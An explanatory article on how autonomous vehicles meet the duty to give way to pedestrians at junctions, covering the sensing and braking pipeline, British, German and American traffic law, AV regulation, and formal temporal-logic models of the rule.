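# How Autonomous Vehicles Give Way to Pedestrians at Junctions: Rules, Braking and Formal Models

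## The turning car and the crossing pedestrian

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, with no human ready to brake, at least within set conditions such as a particular city or type of road. When it turns at a junction, there is often someone on foot in the road it is turning into. The car must then usually give way ("yield" in American law), which means slowing down or stopping so that the other road user can go first. Human drivers mostly do this without thinking, but for an AV, someone has to turn the duty into instructions a machine can follow and make sure the car can carry them out in time. The problem now arises on many streets. Waymo reported over 14 million driverless taxi trips in 2025, and Baidu's Apollo Go service in China had passed 20 million rides by February 2026, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

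Suppose an AV on a main road in a British town slows to 7 m/s, about 25 km/h, to turn into a side road. As it begins the turn, a person steps off the kerb to cross the side road, where there is no traffic light or zebra crossing. Each second, the car travels roughly the width of the road the person is crossing, so it has to respond soon.

Engineers call the car whose behaviour they are describing the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users. The pedestrian here has priority, the legal entitlement to go first where two paths cross. The Highway Code is the official guide to the rules of the road in England, Scotland and Wales. Under Rule H2, in its *Introduction*, turning drivers should give way to people crossing or waiting to cross the side road.

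Drivers and pedestrians have to allow for each other's mistakes, even when they have priority. According to the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the rules only advise people when to give way to others and never give anyone the right of way. Rule 8, in *Rules pedestrians 1 to 35*, confirms that a pedestrian who has started to cross has priority over turning traffic, but it also advises pedestrians to look out for vehicles turning in from behind them and to cross where drivers can see them.

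When a driver must give way also depends on the kind of crossing. At a signalled crossing, lights show each side when to go. A marked crossing has painted stripes and no lights. The standard example is the British zebra crossing, where a driver must give way once a pedestrian has moved onto it, according to the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*. A pelican crossing has lights, but a flashing amber follows the red, and during it drivers may go on only if nobody is still on the crossing. An unmarked crossing is a place where people cross without stripes or lights, like the mouth of the side road in the scene. An AV's map can hold the position of every zebra crossing in a city, and its camera can read a signal, but at an unmarked crossing the pedestrian is the only evidence that anyone has priority.

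### From sensors to brakes

When a pedestrian starts to cross, the car's software has to process the situation before the brakes are applied. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes the classical arrangement of this software as a sequence of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control.

The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They produce images and clouds of points in which nothing is labelled as a person. Detection, the central task of the perception module, turns this raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a pipeline in which separate processes use the same sensor data to locate the car, detect objects, find the lanes and separate the open road surface from everything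 else. A fusion step then combines the results. The entry for the person at the side road might amount to "pedestrian, just off the kerb, walking at 1.4 m/s".

The prediction stage takes the list and forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The most likely forecast is that the pedestrian will walk straight across. A cautious system would also keep a forecast in which the pedestrian stops halfway or turns back.

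The planning module then makes the decision. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning, behaviour planning and motion planning. Roughly, these choose the route to the destination, the manoeuvre to make now, and the exact movement that carries it out. Because designers can't be sure what other road users will do, they often build the behaviour level on Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Planning produces a series of waypoints, which are points on the road with a time attached to each. If the car is going to give way, the waypoints get closer together and end short of the pedestrian.

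The last piece of software converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car's drive-by-wire system sends these over an internal network to the small computers that operate the hardware, and the car brakes.

Many engineers use the word "controller" only for that last conversion. In the literature on traffic rules, it usually means the part of the system that turns the perceived situation into commands to accelerate or brake, so it includes the decision to give way. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, describe a controller of this broader sort for the British junction rule. It goes from "pedestrian ahead" to "decelerate" in a single step, though they acknowledge that a realistic version would pass the request to a separate speed control unit. Such a controller has a few states, such as driving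 on and giving way, and can move from one to another only when a condition called a guard is true. In the scene, the guard might be that a pedestrian is ahead and closer than the trigger distance, the distance below which the controller starts to give way.

Each module in the chain takes the previous module's output as correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AV perception, treats this as a critical trust assumption, because an error in perception can cascade into bad plans and then into hazardous braking or a collision. Suppose detection loses the pedestrian for half a second against a dark parked van. The prediction module then has no pedestrian to forecast, the planner plans for an empty side road, and the controller holds 7 m/s. The car moves three and a half metres closer in that time, even though every module after detection has worked as designed.

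Newer designs train the modules together as one system, known as end-to-end learning, partly because hand-written planning rules often cope badly with the variety of real traffic. With a modular design, however, engineers can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the rest. Traffic rules are also much easier to impose on a modular design, because a guard such as "pedestrian ahead" needs that fact to be represented explicitly somewhere in the system. A jointly trained network may still produce a list of pedestrians, but nothing guarantees that its driving depends on the list in the way a guard would require.

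### Gentle and hard braking

Deceleration is the speed a car loses each second, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). Braking at about 2 m/s² feels gentle to passengers and stops a car travelling at 7 m/s in 3.5 seconds. In an emergency stop on a dry road, a modern car can brake at roughly 7 or 8 m/s², which stops it from the same speed in about one second. Neither time includes the brake delay, which is the time between when a pedestrian could first be seen and when the brakes take effect.

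Road designers use a value between these two. TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, design guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, recommends 11.2 feet per second squared, or 3.4 m/s², for calculating how far ahead a driver needs to see. About 90% of drivers brake harder than that, and drivers braking at that rate can still steer on a wet surface. The figure is deliberately modest and is below the limit of what brakes can do.

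The Highway Code advises human drivers to brake early and lightly in normal circumstances, and to brake immediately in an emergency without locking the wheels. The same preference makes sense for an AV. If the turning car has to brake at 7 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian who has been in plain view all along, an earlier step, such as detecting the pedestrian or deciding to brake, happened too late.

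### What a formal model is

Much of the research on this duty uses formal models. A formal model combines a simplified world, a precise requirement, and a proof or automated check that the requirement holds in that world. The result is valid only under the model's simplifying assumptions.

A very simple model of the scene treats the car as a point moving along a line at speed *v* and the person as a fixed point on the same line. When the gap between them shrinks to the trigger distance *d*, the car begins to brake at a constant rate *b*. It needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so it never reaches the person if *d* is greater than *v*²/2*b*. This proof covers every speed and every braking rate, which no amount of test driving could do. But it assumes that the person stands still, that the brakes act instantly, that the road surface always allows the deceleration *b*, and that the car has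 registered the person by the time the gap is *d*. If any of these assumptions is false, the car may still stop in time, but the proof no longer shows that it will.

Published models are richer but make similar assumptions. Schwammberger and Alves represent a pedestrian as a point that is either present on a piece of road or absent from it. Their road network has no pavements, so they cannot describe somebody walking up to the kerb. They compare the arrangement to a virtual crosswalk that appears whenever a person wishes to cross. They also assume that the car can brake hard enough to stop before it reaches the pedestrian, which the two-point model had to prove. This assumption is reasonable because they aimed to write the rule down precisely, but it means that their formal model does not show that the car will stop in time.

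Researchers also check their models in different ways. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) turns the junction rule into a diagram in which the AV is first away from the junction, then at it, then on it, with choices about pedestrians and other traffic in between. The diagram is a step towards a timed automaton, a model made of states, transitions and clocks, whose possible behaviours software can search exhaustively. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) adds simulation. It breaks the rule's text into small questions that a program can answer at the moment a car turning left crosses the line at the end of the side road, such as whether the car was indicating beforehand and whether there is a pedestrian in the road immediately in front. Using both methods makes sense because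 simulation represents the world in more detail than an exhaustive search does but covers only some of the cases.

### Giving way and avoiding a collision

Whichever method researchers use, they have to choose a requirement. They can require the car to give way to a pedestrian who has priority, or require it not to hit anybody. These requirements are easy to confuse, but a car can meet either one and fail the other.

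The AV in this scene can break the priority rule without hurting anyone. It does so if it holds its speed and turns into the side road while the pedestrian is still a few steps from its path, or if the pedestrian sees it coming and stops to let it pass. Software that checks only for collisions would miss both violations.

Now suppose the person runs out from behind a parked van when the car is two metres away. The guard becomes true, the controller switches to giving way, and the car brakes as hard as it can. The car has followed a rule of the form "if a pedestrian is ahead, decelerate", but it still hits the person because no car can stop from 7 m/s in two metres. A court might still find fault with the driving, since the Highway Code also advises drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see to be clear. A controller that encodes only the duty to give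 way does not include this rule about speed.

The same split also occurs at traffic lights. If the light is green for the car and red for a pedestrian who walks out anyway, a car that drives on has respected priority, but it should obviously brake if it can. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) discusses the version with two cars, where one has a green light and the other is stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red. The paper's principle is that "right of way is given, not taken", so the car with the green light should brake if it has enough distance.

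There is some evidence that real systems are better at avoiding collisions with people than at giving way to them. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 AV systems from research institutions in a Chinese national competition, where the cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic. The monitor recorded violations by comparing each car's path with the legal requirements. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including pedestrians at marked crosswalks, emergency vehicles and oncoming cars. The researchers suggest that many systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority. That is plausible, but they inferred it from how the cars drove, without inspecting the software. They also designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so the result is a poor guide to how often such systems fail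 to give way in ordinary traffic.

Regulators also separate the two requirements. The British government's draft safety principles for automated vehicles, published for comment in June 2026 in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, list obeying traffic rules under one heading and hazard anticipation, perception and reaction under another. Schwammberger and Alves explicitly say that their work deals with the rules, and they point out that reasoning about collisions with pedestrians would require accounting for the direction in which people are moving.

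To stop in time for a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb, the car must detect the person, and its controller must apply the duty to give way while there is still room to stop. The brakes must then deliver the deceleration that the controller commands, given the road surface and the brake delay.

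## What traffic law requires of a turning vehicle

British drivers gained a new duty at junctions on 29 January 2022. Before then, Rule 170 of the Highway Code told turning drivers to watch out for pedestrians crossing the road they were entering, and added: "If they have started to cross they have priority, so give way." The Department for Transport's *Consultation on a review of The Highway Code* (2020) sets this wording beside the department's proposed replacement. The older rule gave no priority to a person standing at the kerb, who could either let the car go by or step out in front of it.

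The current wording comes from the Department for Transport's *Alterations to The Highway Code* (2021), which the department laid before Parliament that December. Drivers should now give way to people waiting to cross as well as people crossing, on the road they are turning out of as well as the one they are turning into. The department put the same duty in a new Rule H2 near the front of the Code, and kept the old sentence about people who have started to cross. The Highway Code's *Updates*, the official list of amendments, shows no later change to either rule.

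Extending the rule to pedestrians who are waiting to cross makes it harder for engineers to implement. A camera can record someone stepping off a kerb, but whether someone is waiting to cross depends partly on what they intend to do, which the car has to infer from where they stand and how they behave. Schwammberger and Alves published their formal version of the junction rule in 2021, when the rule covered only pedestrians who had already stepped off the kerb.

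The phrase about the road a driver is turning out of also needs interpretation. It clearly covers a car leaving a side road while someone is crossing the mouth of that road. Read literally, it also covers a person waiting to cross the main road that a car is about to leave, even if they are beyond the junction and the car will never reach them. Nobody would expect the car to stop for them, but a program needs a condition that excludes this case, such as requiring that the two paths meet.

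Some people objected to the new duty before it took effect. The Department for Transport received nearly 21,000 responses to its consultation. According to its *Government response to the review of The Highway Code* (2021), 68% agreed that drivers should give way to people waiting at a junction and 26% disagreed. Agreement was 95% for people waiting at a zebra crossing. Critics of the junction rule said that drivers would have to predict what pedestrians would do, that cars might stop suddenly, and that "junction" was too broad a term.

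The Department for Transport kept the rule anyway. It argued in its *Explanatory memorandum to the revision of The Highway Code introduction and rules* (2021) that if drivers can judge whether somebody means to cross at a zebra crossing, they can reasonably be expected to do the same at a junction. It also argued that the rule would help older and disabled people, who otherwise have to wait for a suitable gap in the traffic. The second argument seems sound, but the first is weaker. A zebra crossing has only one use, so a person standing next to it probably wants to cross, whereas people at a street corner may be talking, looking at a phone, waiting for a lift or waiting to cross the other road.

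### "Should" and "MUST"

A Highway Code rule with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" restates legislation, and a driver who breaks it commits an offence. A rule with "should" is advice. Breaking it is not an offence in itself, but under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 a court can treat the failure as evidence in a civil or criminal case.

The January 2022 revision of the Highway Code changed only advisory rules, as the Department for Transport told Parliament. At an unmarked side road, drivers therefore only "should" give way, even to someone already halfway across. Zebra crossings are stricter, because drivers "MUST" give way to someone already on the crossing. Since 2022, drivers "should" also give way to people waiting to cross there, under Rule 195. The same applies to parallel crossings, which are zebra crossings with a cycle route alongside.

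| Where the pedestrian is | Unmarked side road | Zebra crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the kerb | Driver should give way | Driver should give way |
| In the road | Pedestrian has priority; driver should give way | Driver MUST give way |

A driver who ignores a "should" can still be prosecuted. Rule 144, which does restate legislation, prohibits driving without due care and attention or without reasonable consideration for other road users. A driver who turns across someone's path might be guilty of that offence, and the prosecution could cite Rule H2 in support.

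*Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a post on Despatch, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) blog for driving instructors, explains how examiners grade a learner's failure to give way. They would normally record an ordinary driving fault if the pedestrian is clearly waiting but standing safely on the pavement, and a serious fault if the pedestrian is in the road and the learner puts them at risk. Examiners also consider how fast the car was approaching, whether other traffic was close behind, how visible the pedestrian was, and whether the pedestrian clearly meant to cross.

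### The Vienna Convention and German law

Countries set their own traffic laws, but many have agreed to common minimum rules in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty. The United Kingdom ratified it in 2018, but the United States is not a party.

Under Article 7, drivers must take extra care around the most vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and in particular children, older people and disabled people. Article 21 adds specific duties at marked crossings. Where no lights or officer control the crossing, drivers must approach slowly enough not to endanger people using it or about to use it, and stop if necessary to let them cross. Where there are lights, a driver turning into a road with a crossing at its entrance must turn slowly and give way to the people on it.

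The treaty protects people much less when they cross at an unmarked side road. Under Article 20, someone who crosses away from a marked crossing must first make sure they will not impede vehicles. Article 21 lets each country forbid drivers from obstructing people who cross at or near a junction with no marked crossing. Britain's Rule H2 goes further than the treaty requires, but only as advice.

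Germany has used this freedom to create a binding duty. Section 9 of its road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), covers turning. Under section 9(3), a turning driver must show special consideration for pedestrians and wait if necessary, whether or not there is a marked crossing. Section 9(6) adds a speed limit that is easy to program. In built-up areas, a motor vehicle of more than 3.5 tonnes must generally turn right at walking pace if pedestrians can be expected to cross the road it is entering.

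Section 26 covers the German equivalent of the zebra crossing. Drivers must approach at moderate speed and, if necessary, wait for anyone who recognisably (*erkennbar*) wants to cross. In Britain, the legal obligation begins only when the pedestrian has moved onto the crossing. The German requirement also partly addresses the objection that British drivers raised, because it makes drivers responsible only for intentions that could have been recognised.

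### How American states differ

In most American states, the law treats the continuation of the pavement across the road at an intersection as a crosswalk, even if nobody has painted one. People crossing the side road in the scene would therefore usually be in an "unmarked crosswalk", and the driver would have a legal duty to them. State laws differ on what the driver has to do and how much of the road has to be clear.

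Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. It doesn't explicitly require the car to stop, or distinguish between halves or lanes of the road. Drivers must also take all due care, and must slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect the pedestrian. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb and walk or run into the path of a vehicle that is close enough to be an immediate hazard.

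Where no signal is operating, section 552.003 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver to stop and yield to a pedestrian who is on the driver's half of the road, or who is approaching so closely from the other half as to be in danger. A program can test the first condition with a map, but the second requires a judgement about danger, and the statute gives no distance for it.

Section 46.61.235 of the Revised Code of Washington requires a driver to stop and remain stopped while a pedestrian is on, or within one lane of, the half of the road that the car is travelling on or turning onto. On a side street with one lane each way, this means the driver must stop for a pedestrian anywhere on the road.

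Under section 811.028 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, a turning driver must stop for a pedestrian in the lane the car is turning into. If the intersection has no pedestrian signal, the driver must also stop for a pedestrian in the lane next to it. If there is a signal, the driver must also stop for a pedestrian outside the lane, but only if that person is less than six feet from it.

These differences can change when a driver must stop by about a second. Suppose a car is turning into a two-lane street with lanes 3.5 metres wide, and a pedestrian steps off the far kerb at 1.4 m/s. In Washington, the driver must stop as soon as the person is in the road. At an Oregon intersection with a pedestrian signal, the duty starts when the person is six feet (1.8 metres) from the car's lane, about 1.2 seconds later. A car at 7 m/s covers more than eight metres in that time. An AV company could program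 a separate rule for each state, or it could use the strictest rule everywhere, in which case its cars would sometimes wait when the law doesn't require it.

### Applying the duty to a car with no driver

All of these rules are written for drivers. The Vienna Convention assumed that every moving vehicle had a driver until Article 34 bis came into force in 2022. Under that article, an automated driving system satisfies the requirement for a driver if it complies with the technical rules and the domestic law on its operation. National legislation must then define compliance and set out who is responsible for a failure.

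In Britain, that legislation is the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, passed in May 2024. It allows the Secretary of State for Transport to authorise a vehicle that satisfies a "self-driving test", meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances where it will be used. To travel legally, it must have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A traffic infraction is anything the vehicle does that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. In deciding whether there would have been an offence, the authorities must assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind.

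The distinction between "should" and "MUST" affects when an AV commits a traffic infraction. An AV commits one if it fails to give way to someone on a zebra crossing, but not merely by turning in front of a person waiting at an unmarked side road, because ignoring advice is not an offence. The turn would be an infraction only if the AV drove badly enough that a human driving the same way would count as careless. A single infraction is enough to give the Secretary of State power to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, so a company that looked only at this part of the Act would have a much stronger reason to program the zebra rule than Rule H2.

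The word "safely" partly closes this gap. When assessing safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten principles. Under Principle 1, self-driving vehicles should follow both traffic law and the Highway Code, with no exception for the advisory rules. Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. However, the explanation below Principle 1 mentions only traffic laws, speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. It is therefore unclear how much weight an assessor would give to the fact that a car usually fails to stop for people waiting at the kerb.

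The Act also requires the principles to aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. Under the draft, AVs need only match such drivers, and a higher standard is rejected partly because nobody has defined one and partly to match the planned international rules. The draft also contains no numerical target. The department decided to describe careful and competent driving through behaviours that assessors can test. Participants in its workshops often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

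A careful and competent driver would presumably follow Rule H2 most of the time, but many good drivers would carry on if a van were close behind and the pedestrian were looking at a phone. The driving examiners' approach may be the best official guide to such cases. DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles for the British market, have adapted the examiners' framework into a set of competencies for AVs. They intend it first for companies that want to run commercial pilots, and the department expects it to support authorisation later. If the competencies treat Rule H2 as examiners do, an AV would lose more marks for endangering someone in the road than for driving past someone on the pavement.

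None of this was in operation in late 2026. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the safety principles take effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them first. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation on the draft was open until 9 September 2026, and the government planned to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027. The Highway Code's passage on self-driving vehicles is still written for cars with someone in the driving seat who is ready to take control when prompted.

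Once authorisations begin, each will name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. If the vehicle fails to give way, the government can investigate the company and issue it a compliance notice or a financial penalty.

International approval rules are on a similar timetable. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes many of the technical regulations for cars, has developed a regulation on automated driving systems. In June 2026, the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted. Its general standard, which is close to the British one, is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to show this through a safety management system and a structured safety case, which is a set of claims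 with arguments and evidence for each. This standard makes manufacturers justify how their cars treat pedestrians, but local traffic law still determines whether a car in Oregon or Bristol has to stop.

In California, where driverless taxis were already carrying passengers, a police officer who saw one break a traffic law had nobody to ticket. Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, has allowed officers since 1 July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice matters mainly because it creates a record for the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the company's permits and can restrict or suspend them. Failing to yield to someone in a crosswalk can lead to a notice, since the duty to yield in section 21950 is part of the Vehicle Code.

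### What the texts leave to the engineer

Rule H2 doesn't define "waiting". Despatch describes people who are waiting as normally standing at the edge of the pavement, actively looking towards the traffic and in the direction they intend to cross. This description is useful to a human examiner but risky as a specification for software. A blind person may not look at the traffic, and, as Rule H1 notes, impaired sight may not be obvious. A system that relied on gaze would fail to recognise that some of the people the rule was meant to help are waiting.

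The word "waiting" also fits badly with people who don't stop. Someone who walks briskly up to the kerb and straight into the road never waits in the ordinary sense, and isn't crossing until their foot leaves the pavement. The Vienna Convention's "about to use" and Germany's "recognisably want to use" describe this person better. Under Oregon law, it doesn't matter whether the pedestrian is waiting, because the driver's duty starts when any part of the pedestrian, or their wheelchair or cane, moves onto the road with the intent to proceed. That is easier to detect, but it leaves the car less time to respond.

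None of these texts specifies how far away a car should be when it starts to respond. The Code gives no distance or time for Rule H2, and the American statutes that measure lanes use them to specify the pedestrian's position, not the car's. A human driver judges the distance from speed and experience. For an AV, someone has to choose it, and that choice determines whether the car can obey the rule. If the car is only three metres away when it first reacts to a person at the kerb, the only option that looks lawful may be an emergency stop for someone who hasn't moved.

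It is just as hard to say when the duty ends. According to a caption to one of the Code's illustrations of Rule H2, drivers should wait for the pedestrian to cross the junction before turning, which suggests waiting until the person reaches the other side. Many drivers go once the person has cleared their half of the road, and the rule does not expressly forbid this. Minnesota's statute is clearer, requiring the driver to remain stopped until the pedestrian has passed the lane in which the vehicle is stopped. A central island on a British zebra crossing divides it into two separate crossings, so a driver on one side does not yet have to give way to someone still walking towards the island on the other.

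Waiting pedestrians create a further difficulty because they may never cross. The Highway Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)* advise them to let approaching traffic pass and not to cross until there is a safe gap. If the driver follows Rule H2 and the pedestrian follows Rule 7, each waits for the other. A human driver might wave the person across, but at zebra crossings Rule 195 advises against waving, flashing the lights or using the horn, since another vehicle might be coming. An AV can stop and wait, but its designers must decide how long it should wait before it classifies the person as not crossing.

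Washington and Oregon require a turning car to stop when the pedestrian is within the specified lanes. Germany requires drivers to wait only if necessary, and California's "yield" and Britain's "give way" also seem to allow a car to slow down so that the person passes well ahead of it. The Vienna Convention defines giving way only in relation to other vehicles, as not forcing them to change speed or direction abruptly. Similarly, under Britain's Rule H3, drivers should not turn if this would make a cyclist going straight ahead stop or swerve. Rule H2, which covers pedestrians, has no such test. An engineer could reasonably adapt the cyclist test and require that the pedestrian never has to stop, hurry or step back because of the car. The car could then often slow down instead of stopping, but it would need to predict how the person will walk and how its own approach will affect them.

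## Writing the duty to give way as a formula

A program can check whether a car gave way only if someone has turned the rule into statements that are either true or false at each moment. Researchers often write these statements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing the order in which things happen. LTL combines simple statements, such as "a pedestrian is on the road", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if... then" (→). It also has four operators that deal with time.

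| Operator | Symbol | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always | □ | The statement is true now and at every later moment |
| Eventually | ◇ | The statement is true now or at some later moment |
| Next | ○ | The statement is true at the next moment |
| Until | U | The second statement is true now or becomes true later, and the first is true at every moment before that |

A trace is a sequence of moments with a record of what is true at each one, and a formula is true or false of a whole trace. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example: always, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement. In symbols, this is □(on road → (slow down U on pavement)). Read literally, the formula requires a car that has already stopped to keep slowing down, so "slow down" has to include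 standing still. LTL also ignores how much time passes between moments, so the formula treats a gap of a tenth of a second the same as a gap of a minute.

### Rule 170 in temporal logic

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, translated the older version of Rule 170, which covered only pedestrians who had started to cross. Their formula for giving way is:

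□ ( watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ cross(RU, JC) → give-way(AV, JC) )

JC stands for the junction and RU for a road user. The formula means that whenever the AV is watching the junction for road users and a road user is crossing it, the AV gives way.

The formula's three main terms are undefined. "Watch" is the most troublesome because it is part of the condition. If the AV isn't watching, the condition is false, so the AV satisfies the formula even if it drives straight at the pedestrian. The Highway Code makes watching a duty in its own right, so a faithful translation would need a separate formula for it.

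"Cross" does not specify whether crossing begins when a foot leaves the kerb or slightly earlier. It also identifies only the junction, not the road being crossed, so it could include someone crossing behind the car. "Give way" has no speed, distance or duration, and the formula doesn't specify whether the car has to stop.

An earlier paper by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, introduces the vocabulary behind these terms. It lists 14 actions, each with a name and the things it applies to. To keep the language simple, the researchers also use "safe gap" for any situation in which the AV needs to take extra care.

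In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) distinguish codification from concretisation. Codification gives a rule its logical structure, and concretisation gives each term a test that a computer can carry out. They write their rules for German dual carriageways in the form "always, if the premise is true, the conclusion is true", and add any exceptions to the premise. The formula for Rule 170 has the same structure, so the rule has been codified, but most of the concretisation remains to be done.

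Alves, Dennis and Fisher wrote a second formula for when the AV may enter the junction. It requires that if the AV is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, then the gap must remain and nobody may cross until the AV enters. Suppose the AV detects a clear road, but a pedestrian steps out before the AV moves. The AV correctly stays where it is, yet the formula is false because someone crossed before the AV entered. The formula constrains the pedestrian's behaviour, which no AV can guarantee. A better formula would require that nobody is crossing whenever the AV enters, or □(enter → ¬cross).

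### Checking an agent that follows the rule

Alves and colleagues did check a property much like this one when they tested their system. They described the AV and the junction as a set of timed automata, then used the tool UPPAAL for model checking, an exhaustive search for any state of a model that violates a given property. All 18 properties they checked held, including one that the AV never enters the junction while a road user is crossing. They confirmed this with one, two and three road users.

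They then programmed the AV as an agent, which is software that chooses actions according to explicit beliefs and goals. For example, the agent enters the junction if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. A second tool, AJPF, checked 12 properties of this program, and these also held. One property is that the agent never enters the junction while it believes a road user is in the position it has checked.

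The properties checked with AJPF mostly concern what the agent believes. If the sensors missed a pedestrian, the agent would drive into the junction and still satisfy such a property.

The modelled world is also simple. The agent's junction has nine squares, and a random generator decides whether a road user is in the way. In the UPPAAL model, a road user is either crossing or away from the junction, so nobody waits at the kerb. The agent always meets a stop or give-way sign and records that it has stopped before it looks for road users, so the model never tests whether the agent could brake in time. The researchers say they did not model speed, trajectory or collision avoidance. They also had to invent time limits for actions such as waiting, because the Highway Code has none.

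Within these limits, the checks show that the agent's decisions are consistent with the rules as the researchers encoded them. The agent also logs the rules it applies, and this record could help an investigator after a crash.

### Forbidden traces at a pedestrian crossing

Another approach is to list what the car must never do. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, apply this to the Vienna Convention's rule that drivers must stop for people who are using a pedestrian crossing or intend to use it. Their formula is:

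□ ¬ ( on crossing ∧ in front of pedestrian )

Both terms describe the car's position. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the left side of the road, facing it. As a car drives past, it is first to the pedestrian's right, then in front of them, and then to their left. This trace is legal on an ordinary stretch of road but forbidden if the car is on a pedestrian crossing when it is in front of the pedestrian.

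This definition avoids judging intention by treating anyone facing the crossing as wanting to use it, even if they are looking at a phone. It also sets no limit on how far away they can be. However, it does give the duty a clear end, because once the pedestrian has walked across the car's path, the car is behind them and may go.

The researchers' software generates possible manoeuvres for the next four seconds and rejects any that break the rules. In a simulated scenario with a pedestrian crossing and one other road user, it generated 139 manoeuvres using one-second steps. It rejected 56 of them, or about 40%, for breaking one or more of the paper's three rules, two of which concern overtaking. Many of the manoeuvres were near-duplicates or physically impossible, so the 40% figure does not measure how often an AV would break the law without this check.

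Shorter time steps made the method much slower. With half-second steps, there were 75,441 possible manoeuvres, and checking each one took about 24 milliseconds, so checking them all would take about half an hour. The researchers proposed grouping duplicates and using a faster checker but had not yet done so.

### Deriving "must stop" from signs and positions

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, start from section 26 of the German traffic regulations, which protects people who recognisably want to use a pedestrian crossing. They represent the scene in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of objects and relationships from which software can draw conclusions. Four example rules lead from the scene to a manoeuvre:

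1. If there are crossing stripes in the zone ahead, the car has registered them.
2. If the car has registered the stripes and the blue crossing sign, and is near the crossing, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car stays in its lane and stops.

The third rule replaces the pedestrian's intention with their position, which is the weakest step. Salem, Haber and colleagues had already noted in their 2022 paper, *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, that the regulations do not specify what makes an intention to cross recognisable. They suggested that experts could use court rulings to support an interpretation.

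The 2024 paper tests the rules in two scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian is right beside the crossing, and the software correctly concludes that the car must stop. In the second, the pedestrian crosses between the car and the marked crossing, outside the zone that counts as "near", so the software infers no intention to cross. It concludes that the car should continue at its desired speed, and the car hits the pedestrian.

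To fix this, the researchers removed the requirement that the pedestrian be in a particular place. They note that German courts have sometimes allowed people to cross without keeping to the markings. But the car now stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people who don't intend to cross. The researchers suggest adding the pedestrian's posture in a later version.

Changing the size of the zone can't solve the problem, because position is only loosely related to intention. A small zone misses people walking quickly towards the road from further away, while a large one includes people waiting for a bus. The ontology at least makes the assumption easy to find. Salem and colleagues argue that direct translations of traffic law into logic tend to hide such assumptions inside the formulas.

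### Adding deadlines and distances

Two extensions of LTL allow formulas to include numbers. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a car that must slow down and stop completely within five seconds, written as slow down U[0,5] stop.

A deadline for stopping does not determine where the car stops. If a car travelling at 7 m/s brakes at a constant rate and stops in five seconds, it covers 17.5 metres. That stop satisfies the formula even if the pedestrian was only ten metres away.

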